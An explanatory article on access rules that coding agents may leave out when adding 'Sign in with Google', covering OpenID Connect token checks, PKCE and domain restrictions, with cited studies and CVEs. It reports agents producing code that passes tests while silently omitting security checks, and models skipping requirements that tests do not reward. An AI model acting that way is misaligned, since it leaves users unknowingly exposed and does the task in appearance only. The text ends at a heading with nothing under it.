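# Do coding agents leave out unstated access rules when they build authentication?

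## How "Sign in with" works and which access rules a request leaves unsaid

Authentication establishes who a user is. Authorization, also called access control, then determines what that user may see or do. A bank's website authenticates a customer when it checks a password, and it makes an authorization decision when the customer asks for the statement of a particular account. The two can fail separately, so an application can identify every visitor correctly and still show them pages they have no right to see.

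Many websites use a button such as "Sign in with Google" to have an outside company, the identity provider, identify their users instead of checking passwords themselves. The application that relies on the provider's identification is called the relying party. Developers now often ask a coding agent to add such a button. A coding agent is a language model that edits files, runs commands and tests, and completes programming tasks over many steps. The developer's request may be only one sentence, which leaves out most of the access rules that a safe sign-in needs.

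### One sign-in, step by step

"Sign in with" buttons rely on two standards, OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect. OAuth 2.0 lets a user allow one application to access data held by another service, as when a photo-printing site fetches pictures from someone's Google Drive. It was never meant to identify people, and *OpenID Connect Core 1.0 incorporating errata set 2* (Sakimura, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) describes OAuth on its own as "incapable of providing information about the authentication of an End-User". Developers used it to identify users anyway, and *The Web SSO Standard OpenID Connect* (Fett, Küsters and Schmitz, 2017) traces several severe security flaws to this practice. OpenID Connect adds a layer to OAuth that tells the application who signed in. The International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for telecoms, has since published the same specification as its own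 recommendation, *OpenID Connect Core 1.0* (2025).

Larkfield, a fictional freight company, has an internal dashboard and an employee called Ana. Before anyone can sign in, Larkfield registers the dashboard with Google. It receives a client ID, which is the dashboard's public name at Google, and a client secret, which works as the dashboard's password. It also tells Google which address users should return to. For applications with their own server, *OpenID Connect*, Google's guide for developers, describes a sign-in that runs roughly as follows.

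1. **Redirect.** Ana clicks the button. The dashboard's server makes up a random value, the state, stores it in her browsing session, and sends her browser to Google. The request carries the client ID, the return address, the state and usually a second random value, the nonce.
2. **Return with a code.** Google identifies Ana, asks for her consent if the dashboard wants information she has not yet agreed to share, and sends her browser back to the return address with a one-time code and the same state. The server compares this state with the one it stored, to make sure that the reply belongs to a sign-in that Ana's browser started.
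3. **Exchange for tokens.** The server contacts Google directly and trades the code, together with its client ID and secret, for two tokens. The access token opens data that Google holds. The ID token identifies Ana.
4. **Reading the ID token.** The server validates the ID token and takes Ana's identifier from it.
5. **Opening a session.** The server looks Ana up in its own user database and starts a session, typically by setting a cookie in her browser. From then on the cookie stands for Ana, and Google has no further part in what she does on the dashboard.

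An ID token is a signed message made up of claims, each a single statement about the user or the sign-in. Ana's might contain the following.

```
{
  "iss": "accounts.google.com",
  "aud": "larkfield-dashboard-client-id",
  "sub": "10482260917735518204",
  "email": "ana@larkfield.example",
  "hd": "larkfield.example",
  "iat": 1796115600,
  "exp": 1796119200,
  "nonce": "n-7Qx2-41c9"
}
```

The issuer (iss) is the identity provider that made the token. The audience (aud) is the application the token is for, here identified by the dashboard's client ID. The subject (sub) is Ana's permanent identifier at Google, which Google advises developers to use as the key to her user record because an email address can change. The times of issue and expiry (iat and exp) are in seconds since 1970, and here they are an hour apart. The nonce repeats the value from the first step, which ties the token to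 this one sign-in. The hosted domain (hd) identifies the organisation that manages the account, and tokens for personal Google accounts don't include it.

The standard requires the first three of these claims and the two times in every ID token. It also requires the relying party to check that the issuer exactly matches the expected provider and that the current time is before the expiry. The relying party must also reject any token that does not list it as an audience. This audience check prevents a token that Ana gave to another application from being used to open her account on this one.

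How much of this the developer has to write depends on the design. In the flow above, the token comes directly from Google over an encrypted connection, so the standard lets developers skip the signature check but still requires the others. With Google's ready-made button, the ID token reaches the server through the user's browser, and Google tells developers to verify the signature as well. "Sign in with Google" can refer to either design, so the agent's choice of design also determines which checks the code must contain.

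OpenID Connect itself appears sound. Fett and colleagues built a detailed mathematical model of the web and proved that the protocol meets its main security goals, including authentication. The proof assumes that the relying party validates its tokens and applies the known defences, so it doesn't cover sign-in code that omits one of those checks.

### What the request leaves unsaid

Suppose a Larkfield developer asks a coding agent to "add Sign in with Google to our staff dashboard". The dashboard already holds orders, customers' addresses and some payroll pages. The agent adds the button, the five steps run, and Ana lands on the home page. The request still leaves at least the following access rules unstated.

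| Left unsaid | Kind of rule | Where the answer is |
|---|---|---|
| The server accepts an ID token only if it names the dashboard as audience | Protocol | The OpenID Connect standard |
| The server checks issuer and expiry, and compares state and nonce with the values it sent | Protocol | The standard and Google's guide |
| Only Larkfield accounts may enter | Policy | Larkfield |
| Contractors do, or do not, count as staff | Policy | Larkfield |
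| A first-time visitor gets an account at once, or waits for approval | Policy | Larkfield |
| Every existing page and data route checks for a valid session before it answers | Project | The dashboard's code |
| The new sign-in fills in the same role field that the older pages read | Project | The dashboard's code |

Protocol rules come from a published standard, policy rules from the owner's decision, and project rules from how the existing code works.

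Requests as bare as Larkfield's seem to be normal. Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *From Preventive to Reactive*, interviewed 15 professional developers about security and then watched 14 of them do small programming tasks with an AI assistant. The task descriptions deliberately contained no security requirements. None of the 14 mentioned security in a first prompt, although they had just been interviewed about it. (Another passage of the paper gives the number as 12 of 14.) In one session the assistant wrote a function for updating user profiles that took the user's identity from the submitted data instead of from the session, so any user could have edited anyone's profile. The developer caught the mistake, but only two of the 14 caught any unstated problem. The sample is small, the study used one assistant, and a research task has lower stakes than a job, but the developers knew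 more about security than they included in their prompts.

Each kind of missing rule has a different remedy. A protocol rule is the same for every application that uses OpenID Connect, so someone can write it down once, in a library or a set of instructions. The agent can then follow it without any information from Larkfield.

Reading the standard does not help with a policy rule. In its guide, Google tells developers to send an unknown user to a sign-up page, and adds that it may be possible to register the user automatically. That is what the shoe shop's owner wants, but on the staff dashboard it would let in anyone with a Google account. Google cannot know which case applies, so its sample code leaves the comparison with a company domain commented out. The word "staff" is a strong hint that outsiders should stay out, and an agent that ignored it would have misread the request. But only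 someone at Larkfield can say whether a contractor with a private Gmail address should get in, or whether a driver should see the payroll pages.

To follow project rules, an agent has to read the code and notice rules that nobody has labelled. In the case study *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents* (2026), an agent moving an old business system to new code kept the restrictions that the old code spelled out as validations but lost others that sat in optional parameters and configuration values. For instance, the old system refused to delete certain consumption codes, some of which came from a setting it loaded from the database at startup. The agent did not carry that restriction over. None of this was login code, but access rules are found in the same places. If half of Larkfield's pages call a session check by hand and the other half inherit it from a shared template, a page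 that an agent adds outside the template is unprotected unless the agent also calls the check.

*Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) provides more direct evidence from applications that people build mainly by prompting an agent. The agents did not reliably preserve earlier security properties when they later added or changed code. The paper gives server-side authorization as an example of a recurring implicit requirement, and proposes turning such requirements into rules that the agent's software enforces at every stage.

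The same rule can fall under different kinds of the three, depending on the existing code. Who may open the payroll pages is a policy question if the dashboard has never distinguished between employees. If the code already contains a payroll role, Larkfield has made the decision and the agent can find it. But a dashboard that was reachable only from the office network may have no session checks, because nobody needed them. The agent will then draw the wrong conclusion from the code, so the owner has to answer the question.

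### Implicit requirements and silent omissions

All the rules in the table are implicit requirements: conditions that safe code must meet but that the request does not state. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Unsaid, Unsafe?*, give a formal version of the idea. Their subject is hardware, specifically the code from which engineers make chips, where a mistake in the finished silicon is there for good. Let *s* be a specification and content(*s*) the constraints it states. Let *w* be a known type of weakness, and O(*w*) the set of obligations that an implementation must satisfy to be free of it. The specification is security-incomplete with respect to *w* when the stated constraints fail to entail at least one of those obligations:

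Incomplete(*s*, *w*) ⇔ there is an *o* in O(*w*) such that content(*s*) ⊭ *o*

Their worked example is a chip component that stores secret keys. To be safe, it must overwrite the keys when it finishes, do the same after an error or an abort, and never expose what remains of them on its outputs before then. It can encrypt correctly without doing any of this, so a description of its purpose can leave out all three obligations, and tests of its function will not detect the omission. The definition does not use the word "security". A specification that requires the memory to read as zero after each operation entails the first obligation, whatever its author intended.

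Yang and colleagues also looked at where engineers record such obligations. OpenTitan, an open-source chip project, requires each component to list its security countermeasures in a configuration file. They counted 283 countermeasures across 28 components, all listed in those files. None appeared only in the functional description, the document a code-writing model would normally receive. OpenTitan is a careful project, and three other chip projects in the study kept no such record.

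The definition doesn't depend on chips, so it also applies to login code, but the failure rates that Yang and colleagues measured do not. Larkfield's nine-word request is security-incomplete because a dashboard could satisfy it and still accept tokens meant for other applications. One might object that the request indirectly includes an audience check, because it names Google's sign-in, which follows OpenID Connect, and OpenID Connect requires that check.

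The objection is fair, and it depends on how much background knowledge counts as part of the request. In *TestJack*, an audit of the tests that score coding agents, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) count more than Yang and colleagues do. They define an implicit requirement as one that follows from the prompt together with the documented behaviour of the existing code. If the prompt's author intends something that no reader could infer, they call the prompt underspecified and don't blame the agent for the omission. Under this definition, Larkfield's missing audience check is the agent's mistake because the standard is public. A missing session check is also the agent's mistake if the pattern is visible in the code. If nobody mentioned a rule against contractors, its absence is the developer's mistake.

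Nobody can directly observe what a reader could infer, so Yao and colleagues use the models' behaviour as a proxy. If more than half of the tested models skip an unstated requirement, they attribute the omission to the prompt. They acknowledge a weakness in this method, which is that models may recognise a requirement and still skip it because tests give no credit for it or because their instructions call for minimal changes. The method would be a poor guide for protocol rules, because the standard requires a relying party to check the audience even if every model omits the check.

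An implicit requirement that the agent meets does no harm. The trouble starts with a silent omission, which has four conditions:

- safe code requires the rule;
- the request does not state it;
- the rule is absent from code that works and passes its tests;
- the agent has not told the user that it is absent.

The last condition is easy to overlook. Suppose the agent ends by saying "anyone with a Google account can currently sign in; tell me if you want to limit this to Larkfield addresses". The code is no safer, but the omission is no longer silent, because the developer now knows there is a decision to make.

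Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, study a related problem they call a silent failure, in which code parses correctly and passes its functional checks but fails a security check. They ran seven agent systems on security-related coding tasks and confirmed 170 such failures by hand among 1,030 runs. In 48.2% of the 170, a necessary defence was missing (omission). In 21.2%, the agent had attempted a defence that did not work (inadequacy), and in the remaining 30.6% it had introduced a new weakness. The distinction between omission and inadequacy is useful for login code, because a dashboard with no domain restriction needs a different repair from one whose restriction doesn't work. The second problem is also harder to spot, because a reviewer who searches for the check will find one.

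These percentages are a poor guide to how often current agents leave out unstated access rules. All seven systems ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model that is now far out of date. The count of "omissions" also includes more than missing rules. In 42 of the 82 cases, the agent left in a dangerous function call from the code it received, and in only 22 was an entire security control absent. Some tasks also named the vulnerability the agent was supposed to repair, so a defence missing from one of those repairs was hardly an unstated requirement.

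### Specification failure and capability failure

A check may be missing because the model could have written it but did not infer that the code needed it, which is a specification failure, or because the model cannot write it correctly even when told to, which is a capability failure. The terms come from Farinha (2026), who points out in *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* that a low score on a security benchmark does not show which failure occurred, because the benchmark gives the agent a task without the security requirements and then tests for them.

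Stating the requirement and rerunning the task with the same model can separate specification failure from a lack of ability. Yang and colleagues did something close to this with five models and 392 chip-design tasks. Given only a description of the function, the models passed the security tests in 23.3% of cases on average. This rose to 54.2% when the prompt told them to write a security analysis first, without giving them any further information, and to 59.4% when it named the relevant type of weakness. The models' ability did not change between prompts, so a large part of the original shortfall was specification failure. The improvement from requesting an analysis alone suggests that the models often had the relevant knowledge but did not apply it until asked. The share of designs that passed the functional tests fell from 76.3% to 63.4% with the analysis prompt and 60.1% with the prompt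 that named the weakness.

The remaining 40% or so should not be attributed entirely to capability. The prompt in the last condition named a type of weakness and left the model to work out the concrete obligations, so some of those failures may still be failures of inference. Farinha lists two further explanations for a failed security test after the agent has received written requirements. The requirements may not cover the weakness, or the test may be wrong and reject correct code. Farinha designed the requirements manual that the study tests, and both explanations favor the manual's users, but the examples are concrete. One test tried to register a user with the password "pass1" and failed an application because it required eight characters. However, one generated program contained a validator that rejected every valid input, which is clearly a capability failure.

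There is some reason to expect that most failures on individual sign-in checks will be specification failures, because the checks are simple. Google's guide explains signature checking at some length but doesn't explain the checks on issuer, audience, expiry and hosted domain, because they "involve only string and date comparisons". A model that can build the rest of the exchange can compare two strings. Project rules are harder to carry out because a simple check has to be applied everywhere. If Larkfield's developer writes "every route must check the session", and the agent protects only 78 of the dashboard's 80 routes, the agent has failed to carry out a stated rule.

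## Checks on the token and on the sign-in exchange

Two public documents contain nearly all the protocol rules that Larkfield's dashboard has to follow. The OpenID Connect standard (Sakimura and colleagues) sets out how a relying party validates an ID token. *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* (Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) covers the messages that the browser, the application and the provider exchange during sign-in. The Internet Engineering Task Force issued it as RFC 9700, and it contains requirements that the older standards lack.

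Both documents distinguish between what an implementer must do, what they should do unless they have a good reason not to, and what they may do, so an instruction to "follow the standard" leaves some choices to the implementer.

### Checks on the ID token

Google signs each ID token with a private key and publishes the matching public key. The server uses the public key to check that Google signed exactly these claims, so a token with an altered user identifier fails. The standard requires the server to use keys that the issuer provides. It also advises against tokens that carry their own key or a link to one, since a forger could sign a token with their own private key and supply the matching public key. Without a signature check, anyone able to send the server a token could write one that names any user.

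The dashboard may skip this check as long as the token comes straight from Google. But if someone later switches the dashboard to Google's ready-made button, the same validation code will accept forged tokens.

If an application trusts only Google's keys, the issuer check adds little to the signature check, because no other provider can produce a valid signature. The issuer check becomes essential once the application accepts several providers, because without it one provider could vouch for another's users.

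The aud claim may list several applications, and the relying party must reject a token that lists one it doesn't trust, even if its own client ID is also listed. Checking the signature and issuer does not replace the audience check, because Google signs genuine tokens for many applications. If the dashboard skips the audience check, every website where Ana signs in with Google may hold a token that also opens her Larkfield account, so Larkfield's security depends on the honesty and care of the people who run all those sites.

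The standard allows a small leeway in the expiry check, usually no more than a few minutes, for differences between clocks. Code that skips the check would accept a long-expired token from an old log file. The expiry time applies only to the token, and Larkfield decides separately how long Ana stays signed in to the dashboard.

The nonce comparison applies only if the dashboard sent a nonce. Sending one is optional when the server fetches the token directly and mandatory when the provider returns all tokens through the browser. An application without this comparison may accept the result of somebody else's sign-in, or of an earlier one, as the response to its own request. Lodderstedt and colleagues add that applications relying on the nonce to detect a stolen code must not use any of the tokens they received, including the access token, until the comparison has succeeded.

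### One condition, two tokens

These checks combine into a single condition for accepting a token *t*:

accept(*t*) ⇔ signed(*t*, *K*) ∧ iss(*t*) = *I* ∧ *C* ∈ aud(*t*) ∧ aud(*t*) ⊆ {*C*} ∪ *T* ∧ now < exp(*t*) ∧ nonce(*t*) = *n*

Here *K* stands for the provider's public keys, *I* for the provider's identifier, *C* for the dashboard's client ID, *T* for any other audiences the dashboard trusts, and *n* for the nonce in the browser session. Larkfield trusts no other audience, so *T* is empty. If the token comes directly from the provider, the encrypted connection may replace the check in the first term. If the dashboard sent no nonce, the last term drops out.

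Suppose Ana's token from the previous section reaches the dashboard at time 1796115605, five seconds after Google issued it. A few minutes earlier, Ana signed in to an online shoe shop with the same Google account. The shop's token has the same issuer, subject, email address and hosted domain as the dashboard's, but a different audience and nonce. The table shows what happens if both tokens reach the dashboard.

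| Term | Token for the dashboard | Token for the shoe shop |
|---|---|---|
| Google's key fits the signature | True | True |
| Issuer is accounts.google.com | True | True |
| Audience is larkfield-dashboard-client-id, and nothing else | True | False (shoe-shop-client-id) |
| Current time is before expiry | True (1796119200) | True (1796118900) |
| Nonce is n-7Qx2-41c9 | True | False (k-3Vd8-90ee) |
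| **Accept** | **True** | **False** |

The second token is genuine. Google identified Ana, and every claim about her is correct, so a rule that admits only Larkfield accounts would also accept it. Only the audience shows that Google issued it for a different application. The nonce comparison also fails in this example, but a dashboard that sends no nonce can't make that comparison. A nonce also doesn't identify the application the token is for, so it can't replace the audience check.

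These omissions are easy to miss because the checks are joined by "and", so removing one can only make the condition easier to satisfy. Ana and everyone else with a legitimate token can still sign in, and a test that signs in a valid user will pass whether the code contains five checks or one. The omission shows up only when somebody presents a token that the dashboard should refuse.

After accepting a token, the dashboard still has to find the right account. The standard makes a subject identifier unique only within one issuer. In their 2017 analysis of OpenID Connect, Fett and colleagues therefore treat the two claims together as the user's identity:

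account(*t*) = lookup(iss(*t*), sub(*t*))

Google's advice to use the subject as the key to a user's record works while Google is the only provider. If Larkfield adds a second provider and keeps the same user table, the key has to include the issuer.

### Checks on the exchange

An ID token can pass every check on the token itself and still belong to a sign-in the user never started. The checks on the exchange tie the provider's reply to the browser and application that started the sign-in.

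Without the state comparison or an equivalent check, Ana's browser could be signed in to another person's dashboard account and she might not notice. Anything she then entered, such as a customer's address, would go into that account. This kind of flaw is usually called cross-site request forgery.

Sakimura and colleagues only recommend a state value. Lodderstedt and colleagues require protection against forged replies but accept any of three methods: a state value that the application ties to the browser and uses once, the OpenID Connect nonce, or PKCE, if the application has made sure that the provider supports it. A sign-in without a state value may therefore still be safe, so a reviewer, or a researcher who counts missing state values in model-written code, has to look for the nonce and PKCE before calling it an omission.

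PKCE stands for Proof Key for Code Exchange. It protects the one-time code that travels through the browser, and it works as follows.

1. Before sending Ana to Google, the server makes up a random secret, the verifier, and keeps it.
2. It computes a hash of the verifier, the challenge, and includes this in the request to Google. A hash is a kind of fingerprint that is easy to compute but impractical to reverse.
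3. When the server later exchanges the code for tokens, it sends the verifier itself.
4. Google hashes the verifier and issues tokens only if the result equals the challenge it received at the start.

Google requires that SHA256(verifier) = challenge, where SHA256 is the hash function. Someone who obtains the code cannot use it without the verifier. If the application has neither PKCE nor a nonce check, somebody else could use a code leaked from Ana's browser to get a session in her name. The client secret does not always prevent this, because it establishes only which application is redeeming the code, not whose sign-in the code belongs to.

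PKCE's designers meant it for apps on phones and computers, which can't keep a client secret. Lodderstedt and colleagues now require it for every application that can't keep a secret and recommend it for those that can, including ordinary websites. An OpenID Connect application with a client secret may rely on the nonce instead, with some precautions. Identity providers must support PKCE. The provider can make the comparison only if the application sent a challenge, so an agent can omit the protection by leaving out one parameter.

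The provider also makes the remaining comparison. Before Google sends Ana back, it compares the return address in the request with the addresses that Larkfield registered. Both documents require the addresses to match character by character. The 2025 guidance allows one exception, for the port number in addresses that point to the user's own device. A provider with a looser comparison might send the code to an address that Larkfield doesn't control.

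Larkfield or its coding agent can weaken that comparison, although neither can write it. Some providers let an application register a pattern, such as any address under a given domain, instead of a full address. Lodderstedt and colleagues report successful attacks on flawed pattern matching and on careless patterns, and they want applications to register only full addresses. They also say applications must not have an open redirector, a page that forwards visitors to whatever address appears in the link. Such a page can send a code or token to another address after it has reached the right website. The page may have nothing to do with signing in, so an agent that reads only the login code won't see it.

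An application that offers several sign-in providers must also remember which one it sent each user to and confirm that the reply came from the same one. Otherwise it could send a code from an honest provider to a dishonest one. This rule doesn't apply to a dashboard that offers only Google, but it would apply once Larkfield added a second provider.

### Three flaws from July 2026

Software that specialises in identity and permissions has omitted some of the same checks. ZITADEL is an open-source platform that manages user accounts and sign-in for other applications. It can also accept signed tokens from an outside identity provider, which makes ZITADEL the relying party. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-55669* (2026), an entry in a public database of flaws in open-source software, this feature validated the signature and the issuer but not the audience. ZITADEL would therefore accept a valid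 token that a trusted issuer had made for another relying party, as with the shoe shop's token. The entry rates the flaw's severity as 4.2 out of 10, and versions 3.4.12 and 4.15.2 fix it.

OSV's *CVE-2026-55689* (2026) describes a related flaw in OpenFGA, an engine that other programs use to decide who may do what. OpenFGA can require an OpenID Connect token from the programs that connect to it. Its code did contain an audience check, but versions before 1.18.0 skipped it if the operator had switched on OpenID Connect and named an issuer but left the audience setting empty. OpenFGA would then accept a token that the same identity provider had issued for an unrelated service.

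A simplified version of this logic (not OpenFGA's actual code) might look like this:

```
if expected_audience is not empty:
    reject the token unless expected_audience is in token.aud
```

Each line looks reasonable by itself. The first may be there so that the program doesn't crash when someone hasn't filled in the setting. Its effect is to replace one term of the acceptance condition with a weaker one:

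*C* is empty ∨ *C* ∈ aud(*t*)

If *C* is empty, this is true for every token. The standard requires the check, but in this program it depends on a setting that the operator can leave blank. Leaving it blank causes no failures, because legitimate tokens still work. A safer program would treat an empty setting as an error and refuse to start, or reject every token, until someone supplies the audience.

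This pattern matters for coding agents because much of their sign-in work is configuring existing libraries and services. An agent could leave out a setting that looks optional without writing any faulty code. A review of the login code might miss the omission because it would be in a configuration file.

OpenFGA and ZITADEL both accepted tokens meant for someone else, but OpenFGA's flaw was rated 6.8 and ZITADEL's 4.2. Under both ratings, an attack would be difficult and would require some existing access. The difference is in the damage to the secrecy and integrity of data, which is rated high in the OSV entry for OpenFGA and low for ZITADEL. The seriousness of a missing audience check therefore depends a good deal on what the login protects.

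In n8n, a workflow automation platform, the error was in the account lookup. Its token exchange feature accepts tokens from outside issuers that the operator trusts. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-59208 Detail*, the US government's record of the flaw, n8n matched outside users to local accounts by the sub claim (the subject) alone and ignored iss (the issuer). n8n's own advisory, reproduced in GitLab's database, explains that two issuers using the same subject value therefore lead to the same local account. If Ana is user 1042 at one issuer and another issuer gives that number to someone else, that person can enter Ana's account with a valid token. MITRE's CVE entry, *n8n* (2026), calls this "Subject-Only Identity Resolution".

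The flaw affects only installations with token exchange switched on and more than one trusted issuer. The Hacker News (2026) reported that administrators who couldn't immediately install the corrected versions (2.27.4 and 2.28.1) could temporarily limit the list to one trusted issuer or turn token exchange off.

With a single issuer, matching by subject alone always finds the right account. It becomes unsafe when an operator adds a second issuer, even if the lookup code doesn't change. Larkfield would have the same problem if a developer asked an agent to "add Sign in with Microsoft" next year. The request would look like a repeat of earlier work, but it would also require changing how the dashboard finds every existing account.

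The three entries appeared on 9 and 10 July 2026. They describe the faulty behaviour but not who or what wrote the code, so they aren't evidence about coding agents in particular. They show that a missing protocol check can remain in widely available security software until someone looks for it.

### What developers left out before coding agents

Developers were making these mistakes long before language models wrote login code. Li and Mitchell (2015), in *Analysing the Security of Google's implementation of OpenID Connect*, searched a list of the top 1,000 websites for those with services in English and found 103 that offered Google sign-in. They had no access to the sites' code, so they recorded the messages that passed through the browser during sign-in and tested suspected flaws on test accounts they had created.

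Of the 103 sites, 69 used the flow in which Google returns only a code through the browser. Another 33 used a hybrid flow, in which a script on the page receives the code and both tokens, then passes something on to the site's server. The remaining site handled everything in the browser. The two main groups had the following problems.

| Missing check | Sites affected | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No state value or equivalent, hybrid flow | 24 of 33 | 73% |
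| No state value or equivalent, code flow | 24 of 69 | 35% |
| Site accepts an access token issued to another site, hybrid flow | 13 of 33 | 39% |
| Site accepts a bare Google user number as proof of identity, hybrid flow | 3 of 33 | 9% |

Together, the first two rows come to 48 of 102 sites, or nearly half.

The third row is a form of missing audience check. Although an access token isn't meant to identify anyone, 15 of the hybrid sites used one to decide who the user was. Only two of the 15 first checked the token with Google. On the other 13, the operator of any other website with Google sign-in could have entered users' accounts. The three sites in the fourth row treated a number as if it were a password, although it was often visible in the user's public Google+ address.

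Li and Mitchell attribute the problems partly to developers who preferred simplicity to security and partly to Google. Google's programming interface filled in most of the sign-in request, so a developer had to supply only the client ID and the permissions wanted. It also generated a state value, but on the researchers' own test site the value that reached the page's script was empty, so a developer who wanted this protection had to add a separate state value. Google's written advice recommended doing so, but its sample code for sending the result back to the site's server contained no state value. Nearly three quarters of the hybrid sites had none either. The study makes it plausible that their developers copied the sample, but can't prove it.

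In *Detecting Misuse of Security APIs*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2023) reviewed 69 papers, nine of them about OAuth, on how developers misuse security APIs. They mention a study that also found misuses in sample code, this time in an OAuth API's own documentation, and warn that developers may copy such code without understanding its consequences.

The 2015 percentages are only a rough point of comparison for model-written code. They describe popular sites and an interface that Google offered eleven years ago. The researchers could see only messages in the browser, so they may have missed flaws on the servers. They also could not always tell whether a site in the code group used OpenID Connect or plain OAuth.

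Some omissions were not the developers' fault, because nobody had yet written the rule down. In *A Comprehensive Formal Security Analysis of OAuth 2.0*, Fett, Küsters and Schmitz (2016) tried to prove OAuth secure using the web model they later applied to OpenID Connect. The proof failed at first because they found four attacks that worked even when everyone followed the known recommendations. In one, the provider could inadvertently forward a user's password to the application or to an attacker. Another was the confusion between providers described above, which let an attacker impersonate any user. The last two could sign a user in under an attacker's name or make an application use the attacker's data instead of the user's.

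The researchers confirmed all four attacks on real implementations, proposed fixes, and then completed the proof for the corrected protocol. The groups responsible for the standards accepted the findings. In their 2017 analysis of OpenID Connect, the researchers started from a list of known attacks and pitfalls and used it to derive guidelines for developers. Daniel Fett later co-edited RFC 9700, which requires any application with several providers to guard against confusion between them.

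The list of protocol rules has therefore grown. A sign-in built in 2015 that offered several providers and followed every recommendation published at the time would fall short of today's guidance. A coding agent that imitates older code could produce the same shortfall, even if that code was exemplary when it was written.

The rule for comparing return addresses was written down but open to interpretation. Innocenti, Golinelli and colleagues (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Redirect URI Validation Falls Short, Literally*, examined how 16 popular identity providers apply it. The original OAuth standard calls for a "simple string comparison" and refers to another document for the details. That document describes comparing two addresses character by character until they differ, both end, or only one ends. It doesn't state that the comparison fails if only one ends. A provider might therefore accept an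 address that begins with the registered one and then continues.

Six of the 16 providers accepted changes to the path, which is the part of the address after the domain name, and ten were open to added parameters. Innocenti and colleagues conclude that the guidance was incomplete, so a provider could follow it faithfully and still be vulnerable. They acknowledge that this is a charitable reading. Most programmers would treat two strings of different lengths as unequal even without a standard that required it, and some of the 16 may have made a mistake. An attacker can't use these flaws alone to get into an account. The application or the provider must also have another weakness.

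They also cite earlier tests with a tool called OAuch, in which only 34% of identity providers validated the return address correctly. Getting sign-in right is part of these companies' business, so they have far more reason to study the standard than a developer who adds a login button once.

The 2025 guidance is less ambiguous and requires the provider to ensure that the two addresses are equal. It gives no new percentages, but Lodderstedt and colleagues observe that many applications still don't use or check the state value properly, so they require providers to block one attack that a correct state check would have prevented. They also report that providers very often skip a second comparison of the return address, which the standard requires when the application exchanges its code for tokens. They suggest this may be because the check "doesn't seem to be security-critical from reading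 the specification".

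## Limiting sign-in to one organisation

The shoe shop's token was genuine, but Google had issued it for another application. A token can also be genuine, current and issued for the dashboard, and still belong to someone whom Larkfield doesn't want inside. Unless Larkfield changes a setting, Google will issue a token for the dashboard to anyone who has a Google account and clicks the button. The application therefore has to make a second decision:

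enter(*t*) ⇔ accept(*t*) ∧ allowed(*t*)

The first term stands for the protocol checks, and the second for a policy rule that Larkfield has to supply, either in the request or when the agent asks. If the agent leaves out that rule, anyone with a valid token can open the staff dashboard.

### What each admission rule proves

| Rule | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The email address ends in @larkfield.example | The account carries a Larkfield address | Whether Larkfield manages the account |
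| The hosted-domain claim (hd) is larkfield.example | The account belongs to the Google organisation that now uses this domain | Whether a different organisation used the domain before |
| Microsoft's tenant identifier (tid) is Larkfield's | The account is in Larkfield's own Microsoft directory | Which people and programs in that directory should enter |
| The address is on an invitation list | Someone at Larkfield chose to admit its owner | Whether the person signing in is that owner |
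| The provider admits only internal accounts | The provider turns outsiders away | Whether someone will change the setting later |

The domain of an email address is weak evidence that someone belongs to an organisation, though it is the obvious thing to check. People can open a personal Google account with an address from another email provider, and that address then appears in the token. Google tells developers to identify an organisation's members by the hosted-domain claim instead of the domain of their address. The token's email_verified claim doesn't prove membership either, because Google may have verified the address when the person opened the account, and the address may have changed hands since.

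The hosted-domain claim is stronger evidence because personal accounts lack it, but it still depends on Google's own verification. Criminals got around that verification to create accounts in Google Workspace, Google's email and office software for organisations, according to Krebs on Security's *Crooks Bypassed Google's Email Verification to Create Workspace Accounts, Access 3rd-Party Services* (2024). A relying party can't correct such a mistake by checking the token more carefully.

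Microsoft's identity service, Entra ID (formerly Azure Active Directory), keeps a separate directory for each organisation, which Microsoft calls a tenant. Each tenant has a permanent identifier, which the token carries in the tid claim. In its advice on validating claims, Microsoft tells developers to always compare this identifier but calls this only the first step. A tenant contains accounts for programs as well as people, so a rule that admits the whole tenant may admit those programs too. Microsoft recommends putting the permitted users in a group and checking group membership.

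An invitation list can admit a contractor whom a domain or tenant rule would exclude. Its weakness is that the person who sends the invitation usually knows only an email address. Google considers its token sufficient proof that a user owns a Gmail address, or a verified address in an account that has a hosted domain. For any other address, it recommends a password or another test. If Larkfield invites a contractor at a Gmail address, the token is therefore good evidence that the contractor is the one signing in. If the address belongs to another provider, the dashboard should first confirm it, for example by emailing a link. After the first sign-in, the dashboard can store the issuer and subject and use them instead of the address to recognise the contractor.

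The last method requires no code. Google's *Manage App Audience* explains that a company with a Google Cloud organisation can mark a project as "Internal", and Google then shows outsiders an error. The alternative, "External", admits any Google account. An external project can be set to "Testing", which normally limits it to 100 named test users. However, Google exempts applications that request only a name, email address and profile, and it says that the exemption covers "Sign in with Google", so listing five colleagues as test users would not keep other people out of Larkfield's dashboard.

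Because this setting is in Google's console, a reviewer can't tell from the code alone whether the dashboard is open to outsiders. Code with no domain check may be safe only until somebody switches the project to "External" to let in one contractor.

### Three accounts at the staff dashboard

Suppose three people sign in. Ana works at Larkfield. Ben used to work there and still has a personal Google account with a Larkfield address. Carla works for another freight company, Northquay, which also uses Google Workspace. All three tokens list the dashboard as their audience and pass every protocol check.

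| | Ana | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | ana@larkfield.example | ben.reed@larkfield.example | carla@northquay.example |
| Hosted domain | larkfield.example | None | northquay.example |
| **No check** | Enters | Enters | Enters |
| **Email check** | Enters | Enters | Refused |
| **Hosted-domain check** | Enters | Refused | Refused |

Without a check, a stranger can sign in as easily as Ana. The email check stops Carla, and it would also stop Ben if his personal account used a Gmail address, so a developer who tests it with a private Gmail account will see it work. Only the hosted-domain check shows that Larkfield doesn't manage Ben's account.

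Ben's situation can occur in practice. In December 2023, Truffle Security, which looks for leaked passwords and keys, reported in *Google OAuth Is Broken (Sort Of)* that employees could create personal Google accounts with their company email addresses and keep using them after they left. Their former employer's administrators could not see or delete these accounts. Truffle used such accounts to join Slack and Zoom. Most of the services it tested relied on the email address and ignored the hosted domain.

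The hosted-domain check would reject the contractor with a Gmail address even if Larkfield wanted to admit them. It would also let every Larkfield employee into the dashboard, including the driver who perhaps shouldn't see the payroll pages.

### Why a hint in the request is not enough

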